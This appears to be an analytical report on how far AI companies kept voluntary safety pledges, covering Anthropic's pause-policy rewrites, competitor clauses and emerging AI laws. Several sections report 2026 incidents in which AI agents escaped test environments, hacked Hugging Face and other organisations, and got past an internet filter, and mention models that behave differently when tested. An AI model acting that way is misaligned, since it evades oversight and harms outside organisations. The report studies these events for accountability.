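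The dispute is over the wording of the Seoul pledge, which requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model but sets no date for publishing the results. Google may therefore have met the literal terms if it tested the model first. But calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse for withholding the report, since any risk to the public comes from people using the model, whatever its label. If a company can delay its report by choosing a label, the pledge also loses most of its value to outsiders who want to judge a model before millions of people use it.

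OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 has more support in the text of the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models. But each company decides which of its models qualify. Before xAI published any results for Grok 4, an adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He may well have been right, but for six weeks nobody outside the company could check.

A safety report published on time can still describe rushed testing. Transformer recounts a *Washington Post* article in which OpenAI staff said the company had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week in 2024 and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI told the newspaper that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. None of the White House promises specifies how long testing should take, so a one-week test could count as keeping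 them.

A company that waits to release a model until its tests and report are complete loses sales and attention to faster rivals. It loses much more this way than it spends on writing the report, and the loss grows as rivals release models more often.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a research team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Few AI safety pledges have been so precise, and OpenAI could keep this one by deciding who used its chips, without having to invent anything.

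Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had a lot more to do on safety. That summer, in reply to questions from American senators, OpenAI said it had always meant the 20% of computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team. The original wording partly supports this, since it dedicated the computing power to a problem, but that problem was controlling future superhuman systems. Safety work across the company also includes tasks such as stopping today's chatbot from giving dangerous advice. OpenAI had therefore widened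 what counted towards the pledge, which made it easier to keep.

The words "up to then" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of what it had in July 2023 is 10% of its total a year later, 5% after two years and just over 1% after four. The pledge would have been hardest to keep at the beginning, when chips were scarce, ChatGPT was growing quickly and the team reportedly lacked computing power.

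OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would settle the dispute. The pledge was precise, but outsiders could not check whether the company kept it, and the public learned of the dispute only because people left the company and talked. The pledge is best classed as revised, with an unverifiable result.

### Has adherence improved?

The most detailed assessment from 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The table compares the overall grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

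| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D– |
| Alibaba Cloud | D– | D– |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral AI | Not included | F |

One company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. These changes are less informative than they look. OpenAI's new score of 2.28 is almost a C+, and another page of the same index lists it as a C+. The institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades. The grades also measure safety practice in general, not just whether companies kept their promises.

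The expert graders may also be stricter than most. Axios points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, so the graders had less information about them. But the index's facts about the Seoul pledge don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI risk, and they show almost no change. Of the seven signatories it covers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, and Z.ai and Mistral had not, which matches METR's list from late 2025.

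In the index's grades for safety frameworks, the five companies that had signed in Seoul and published a framework got between B– and D. The two that had signed but not published got a D– and an F, no better than the F and D– given to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed. The graders gave companies without a framework some credit for signing relevant safety commitments, though one grader dismissed such commitments as generic. With so few companies, the comparison is only suggestive.

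The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their published frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. These assessments rest partly on the companies' own reports, and the experts found that almost no company gets a fully independent review of its safety tests.

In some areas the companies have done more since Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had done so, but not which companies had shared what. Meta's rewards for outsiders who report flaws now cover catastrophic risks. xAI promised in 2025 to keep publishing the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, after unauthorised changes to them had twice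 caused scandals. It did publish them, but as of June 2026 it had last updated the published version in December 2025.

The companies have done less in other areas. None of the nine had run a *human uplift trial* on the leading model that the index examined. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task, such as planning a biological weapon, with and without the model's help. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after it was already in wide use inside the company. That is compatible with a promise to test before public release, but it leaves the period of internal use largely unexamined. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause development, and all four have dropped bans on military uses of their models.

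The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also says that companies have fulfilled their voluntary commitments inconsistently. It adds little independent support because it relies for this claim on a single study, whose highest and lowest scores match those of Wang and colleagues. No one appears to have repeated their count with later evidence, so there is no direct measure of whether companies now keep more of the White House promises. The available evidence suggests that companies have published more documents and some have improved their practices, but not that companies in general are keeping more of their promises.

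### Which promises companies kept most often

The White House scores combine promises of very different difficulty. Individual questions show more clearly what companies were willing to do:

| Promise | Companies that showed they had kept it | Cost and commercial value |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the model can do | 16 of 16 | Doubles as advertising |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Cheap, since joining a government consortium was enough |
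| State what users must not do with the model | 15 of 16 | Cheap, and may reduce legal risk |
| Have outsiders red-team the model | 8 of 16 | Takes time and may delay a launch |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws in AI systems | 8 of 16, at least in part | Fairly cheap, but exposes weaknesses |
| Publish the results of safety evaluations | 5 of 16 | May embarrass the company or give critics material |
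| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 | Gives officials access to the company's models |

Companies most often kept the promises that were inexpensive and commercially useful. Every company described its model's capabilities, for example, which customers want to know anyway. But half the signatories had no qualifying scheme to reward people who report flaws, even though such a scheme costs a large company very little and can help it fix problems before criminals find them. Companies tended to score low on promises that let outsiders discover something unflattering.

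The scoring method could explain part of this pattern. A company can red-team its model in private and get no credit for it, whereas keeping a promise to publish something always leaves public evidence. Promises to publish will therefore score higher than the rest, even if companies keep all of their promises equally well.

Outsiders can check whether companies kept the promise on public reporting, because every part of it requires publishing something. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities and 15 reported prohibited uses, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. This may be partly because several of the other 11 mainly build products on other companies' models or make less capable ones, so they had fewer dangerous abilities to test for. That is a weaker excuse for Microsoft and Apple, which both had large research staffs and their own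 models.

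## Promises to pause AI development, and why they were rewritten

Stopping work on its next model is a much bigger sacrifice for an AI company than publishing test results. In 2023 Anthropic promised to do so under certain conditions, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar policies. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise with one that depends largely on what its rivals do. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training anyway, after their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

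### How a conditional pause works

In a conditional pause pledge, a company names a dangerous capability, a test for it and a set of safeguards, and promises to stop if a model has the capability and the company lacks the safeguards. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe. Anthropic would then have to guard the model's weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. If it couldn't, it would pause training.

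The test has to give a warning before the model is dangerous. Anthropic measured progress in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power needed to produce an equally able model without any improvement in training methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and aimed for tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, the test should give a warning from 100 units. A model that triggers no warning at 99 units is tested again at 396, well below 600.

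A safety margin works only if someone knows roughly where the dangerous level is. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. It dropped the margin from the policy because the science wasn't mature enough to support it.

Every other part of the pledge also requires judgement. There is no agreed threshold for "substantially". The 2023 policy contained one precise trigger for ASL-3, which was success on half of a set of tasks related to a model copying itself. Anthropic removed it a year later after deciding that such abilities did not need ASL-3 protection. Test results are also open to interpretation. A model may do poorly because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out, and doing well may show only that it knows a lot of biology, not that it could help a beginner make a weapon.

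Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough is no easier. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, saying that the few employees capable of it did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it activated ASL-3 for the first time.

Finally, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company itself judged whether its pledge to pause applied. The chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. They could also approve temporary measures in place of the full safeguards if these gave the same level of assurance. They had to share their decisions with the board.

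### How Anthropic's promise changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, no longer contains that general promise.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
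|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to stop | A model nears a danger level and the safeguards aren't ready | The same, unless temporary measures protect equally well | It has a highly capable model, and either a clear lead or rivals that can all show they contain the risk |
| If rivals are careless | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic might lower its safeguards | No promise to stop |
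| If the evidence is unclear | Pause and investigate | Act as though the model had reached the threshold | Use "best judgment" |

Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. It promises to delay development if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

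The last row of the table may matter most in practice. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as dangerous, so doubt led to stricter safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases the promise tends not to apply.

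Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. If the risks other developers create anyway are a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company.

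Under this report's definitions, the pause pledge counts as revised because the new version is narrower. Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the levels at which the old promise would have been hardest to keep.

As with BP's output cut, one can ask whether the company had said in advance what would change its plans. Anthropic had, but those conditions had not been met. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen the policy substantially if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. By 2025 it had added a broader exception, which applied if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. But version 3.0 of the policy describes the problem of pausing while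 others push ahead as one that "has not yet arisen". Anthropic made the change through its ordinary procedure for updating the policy, which in 2023 it had expected to use mostly for incremental changes.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study was finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its case was weak because the results were uncertain.

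The second reason was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, and the US federal government had made little progress on regulation. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

The third was that Anthropic might be unable to reach the higher levels alone. It found that it could afford the ASL-3 safeguards. But RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable governments, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but argued that this would go against the policy's purpose.

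Keeping its promise had been a moderate burden for Anthropic at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but was about to become an enormous one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, thought that the security implied by the next levels would have meant pausing, potentially for years, or accepting limits on the use of its models that would have had much the same effect. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years.

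He also described a pressure that distorts the company's assessment of risk. The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold know that a "yes" may stop the company's main work. This matters little when the evidence is clear, but when it is ambiguous, they have a strong reason to keep looking for grounds to say "no", which can bias the result even if nobody lies. A stricter penalty makes the bias worse, so a pledge with a very demanding final step can weaken the tests that are supposed to trigger it.

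In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that a model had dangerous biological abilities, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The pressure did not prevent a cautious decision when the safeguards were practical to adopt. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Pressure could affect a decision like that, though this doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

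The rewrite reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, because declaring a model highly capable can still oblige Anthropic to delay. The company now also has a reason to conclude that its rivals are close behind or careless.

Karnofsky also argued that the policy's main purpose had always been to make companies work harder on safeguards, not to bring about a voluntary pause, and that it had succeeded. He credited it with making Anthropic's models much more resistant to jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, which had required cooperation between many teams with other priorities. This is credible, but he was defending a change he had pushed for. The 2023 text also gave pausing a prominent place, with the commitment to pause in bold type and a promise that Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford one. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible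 for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

### The critics' case

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from AI companies are worth nothing. Other companies have little reason to make such a promise if the one best known for its caution won't.

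Critics also make a more specific complaint, that Anthropic made an unconditional promise conditional and then described the condition as though it had always been there. They argue that if the company had meant "we will pause if our rivals do too", it could have written that in 2023. The texts largely support the critics, although the first version did have an emergency exception, which was far narrower than the later ones.

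Mowshowitz also writes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment", which goes too far. Outsiders can check whether the risk reports appear on time, and Anthropic promises to delay in the two situations described above. But the company can rewrite these promises as it rewrote the earlier one, and people who relied on the old text have good reason to give the new one less weight.

Mowshowitz also discusses an objection that is harder to answer. If Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, then the experiment in voluntary self-governance has failed, even if the company deserves some credit for noticing. Anthropic would largely agree that companies cannot manage the highest risks by themselves, since version 3.0 recommends that third parties decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic and its critics disagree about what a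 company should do until such third parties exist. The critics would have it keep the strict promise and accept the consequences. Anthropic answers that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This argument is strongest if the other developers would carry on exactly as before, and much weaker if a pause by a leading company would shock governments into acting. Karnofsky expected that, with ambiguous evidence, most people would see such a pause as crying wolf.

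### Four more revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require it. This signals an intention, but a company can strongly consider pausing and decide against it. Another revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewer, which gives people outside management more say.

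The July version also redefined the threshold for automated AI research, which determines whether a model is "highly capable" and so whether the promises to delay can apply. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation.

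Suppose, for example, that AI systems normally improve by a factor of 9 each year. A chip shortage would have cut this to 3, but AI tools keep it at 9. Progress is much faster than it would have been without the tools, yet the model has not crossed the threshold by this second route, which would require a yearly factor of about 81, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady pace might well stay steady. That aim is reasonable, but it also means that AI could be doing a large share of the research without triggering either promise to delay.

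### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

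Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It named no event that would change its plans and no procedure for announcing a change.

OpenAI's clause comes closest to the useful kind of condition, because outsiders can see a rival's release and would learn of the adjustment. Anthropic's 2025 exception was looser in one respect, because it could apply when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. But it required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

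All such clauses rest on the argument that one more careless company adds little risk when others are already careless. Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Each company can truthfully say that the other four account for 3.9% and that it adds only about one percentage point, but if all five reason this way, none of them reduces the total.

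### Two companies deciding whether to pause

An invented example shows why a company might want a condition on its rivals' behaviour. Companies A and B must each decide whether to pause for a year while they develop better safeguards. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for them, including the risk of a disaster:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
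| **A continues** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both companies do best if both pause, and each does worst if it pauses alone. If company A thinks company B will pause with probability q, A's expected payoff is 10q from pausing and 8q + 4(1 – q) from continuing. Pausing is better only if q is more than two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of pausing will therefore continue, even though both would prefer that both pause.

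Suppose A promises to pause only if it can see that B has paused. A then gets 10 if B pauses and 4 if B doesn't, and no longer risks getting 0. Such a condition can make a company willing to promise a pause it would never promise unconditionally. It also gives B a reason to pause, because B can now bring about the outcome both prefer.

The condition leaves several problems unsolved. If both companies make the same promise, each may wait for the other, so that neither pauses even though both have kept their word. To avoid this, they need to agree on a date or on who goes first.

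Each company also needs to be able to check that the other has paused. If B announces a pause but there is a 40% chance that it is secretly continuing, A expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 from pausing and 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 from continuing, so A continues. A pause is harder to verify than a soy field because a company can train a model inside its own data centres without outsiders seeing it.

More companies make the problem worse. If A has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is only 59%. If a single holdout does as much damage as B did in the example, A will not pause. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protection has this weakness, because it requires strong evidence about every rival with a highly capable model.

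The payoffs may also be less favourable to pausing. If continuing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, because the winner would dominate the market, each company does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses. A promise to pause if the other does is then no more credible than Susan's promise to work hard in Farrell and Rabin's example. A penalty of more than 2 for continuing while the other pauses would restore the original incentives, but somebody has to be able to impose it.

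Anthropic's other promise, to delay if it has a clear lead, covers a case in which a company loses little by pausing alone. If A is so far ahead that pausing alone leaves it with 7 instead of 0, it should pause even if B continues. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, in which a company loses the most by pausing alone and the public arguably has the most to fear.

### The pauses of 2026

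OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with each other's safeguards:

| Pause | Trigger | Did a pledge require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: some training stopped for two weeks, and its largest planned run put on hold | An attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, and concern about the hacking abilities of its model Astra | Possibly in part |
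| Anthropic, summer: higher-risk training stopped for several weeks | Security failures, after its models had breached three organisations during tests | Apparently not |
| OpenAI, September: other training and tool use stopped for its most capable models | An agent in training got past a filter on internet access | Possibly in part |
| OpenAI, September: planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given | Unclear |

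The first pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest danger level in its framework. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August and started the large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

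Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some of which took place as early as April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, the company said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on.

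OpenAI's second pause came after an agent evaded an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Both explanations could be true, since the September incident may have been the last of several. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

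It is unclear how far existing pledges required these steps. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. That gave the company a reason to stop work it could not secure, but OpenAI decides what counts as adequate. Anthropic's two promises to delay depend on a highly capable model and the position of its rivals, not on a security failure, so its pause looks like a use of the freedom it had reserved in April. The Seoul commitment not to develop a model applies only if a company cannot keep the risk below the threshold it set.

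The two August pauses were short. OpenAI said it would end the September pause only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, which again left the decision to the company. The reports on that pause and on GPT-6.1 Astra date from late September, so they don't show whether OpenAI had resumed the training or revived the release by December.

These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop by itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic did so without waiting for every rival. But a pause of a few weeks sets a company back far less than the years that Karnofsky feared. The two companies also had much more reason to stop than a developer whose model shows dangerous biological knowledge in a test but has harmed nobody. Continuing after an agent had escaped could have led to another break-in, lawsuits and regulatory action, so much of the benefit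 of a pause went to the company that paused.

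## What outside checks and legal force change

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and resume training. European carmakers had similar freedom over a promise to cut carbon dioxide emissions until 2009, when the European Union replaced the promise with binding limits. Comparing the years before and after 2009 gives some idea of what legal force adds, although other things also changed.

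### The carmakers' promise and the law that followed

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that by 2008 its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The average for all new cars had been about 186 grams in 1995. The promise was joint and set no targets for individual companies, so a maker of heavy cars could rely on makers of small ones to cut emissions.

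By 2008 the average new car sold in the EU still emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The carmakers blamed safety rules that added weight and customers who wanted bigger cars. The Commission had already concluded in 2007 that they would miss the target. In April 2009 the EU passed a law that set an average limit of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target and faced a fine for exceeding it. At the full rate of €95 per gram per car, a company that sells a million cars averaging 3 grams over its target owes €285 million.

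The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, and reached about 120 in 2015. It fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and by about 4.9 grams a year after that. The law contributed to the faster decline, but so did high fuel prices in 2008, a recession that pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and new taxes in several countries based on cars' emissions.

These figures also come from laboratory tests, and carmakers got better at scoring well on them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. By that estimate, real emissions fell from about 185 grams to 170, or 8%, while the official figure fell 30%. Most of the gap appeared after 2008. A large fine for missing a number gives companies a reason to improve that number in the cheapest way.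 The EU eventually had to replace the test.

Governments revise laws too. In 2025, after carmakers complained that electric cars were selling too slowly, the EU let them meet that year's tighter limits by averaging over three years. But legislators made that change in public, whereas BP withdrew its output target in a footnote.

### Sugar in British food and drink

Britain tried a voluntary programme and a tax at about the same time. Public Health England, a government agency, asked food companies to remove 20% of the sugar from products such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate by 2020. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the request, and many made no individual pledge, so this is a less direct example of a voluntary pledge than the carmakers' case. The government announced a levy on sugary soft drinks in 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. The initial rates were 18 pence a litre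 for drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 24 pence for those with 8 grams or more.

Between 2015 and 2020, the sales-weighted average sugar content fell by 3.5% in the foods and by 46% in the drinks subject to the levy. A company selling 100 million litres of a very sugary drink could save £24 million a year by cutting its sugar to below 5 grams, and many companies changed their recipes before the levy started.

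But sugar is also much easier to take out of a drink. A sweetener can replace it in lemonade, whereas in a cake or a chocolate bar it provides bulk and texture. Within the voluntary programme, sugar fell by roughly 15% in breakfast cereals and hardly at all in chocolate. Milk-based drinks are a better comparison, because they were exempt from the levy and had only a voluntary target. Their sugar content fell by about 30% between 2017 and 2020. The government had warned that it would reconsider the exemption if companies made too little progress, so this result suggests that a credible threat can achieve much of what a law would where the change is feasible.

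### Four ways to give a pledge legal force

A legislature has options between leaving a pledge alone and replacing it with detailed rules. It can require companies to publish a policy and follow it, which is what the newer AI laws mostly rely on. It can also punish deceptive statements about what companies do, or require an independent audit. Or it can set direct rules, as the EU did for cars.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework, much as companies promised to do in Seoul, and they must also follow it. They must report certain serious incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic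 risks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

Under SB 53, the company still chooses most of what its framework contains, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that can't legally break its current promise can therefore still replace it with a weaker one. An earlier draft of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

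New York followed California with the RAISE Act, and Illinois did so with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in all three states that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody could have broken its main duties before then.

| | Duties apply from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
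| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's maximum penalty for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue is $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of that company's revenue.

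The EU AI Act goes further than the American laws by directly requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply and calls for outside evaluators in many cases. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the regulator by other means that it meets the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

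Signatories give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office but often don't have to publish them in full. Mistral could therefore sign the code and still not have the public framework it had promised in Seoul. This arrangement gives the regulator more information but may not do the same for the public. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these provisions.

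### Early tests in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as having "High" hacking ability. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from acting against the company's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The state does not appear to have penalised OpenAI. The dispute shows how vague wording can survive the move from pledge to law, since a court can enforce a framework only as far as it can tell what the company promised.

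According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 didn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. The law requires a company to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and the attack injured nobody. Legislators had defined reportable incidents before anyone had seen one like this. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake.

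California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. His office counts at least 80 such incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has. No court has tested the allegations.

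California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also seeks $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026), though the court order may matter more than the penalty, however violations are counted. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every person who saw a misleading statement, a million readers would bring it to $2.5 billion.

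This case relies partly on the law against deceptive statements, which applies to companies in any industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is using similar powers to investigate several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Regulators can apply these powers to voluntary pledges without a new AI law. The powers work best against false descriptions of current practice, as Tesla's dispute with California's vehicle regulator showed, and less well against promises that a company made sincerely and later abandoned.

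### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a company and have roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. The British evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing still holds.

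The companies and evaluators then argued over who would control the reports. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. Anthropic reportedly softened its position within days.

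By late November the companies had announced these arrangements:

| Company | Evaluator | Work and access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with offices, company hardware and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews one chapter of a risk report; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Tests of models; early stage |
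| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models covertly resist control; two public reports |
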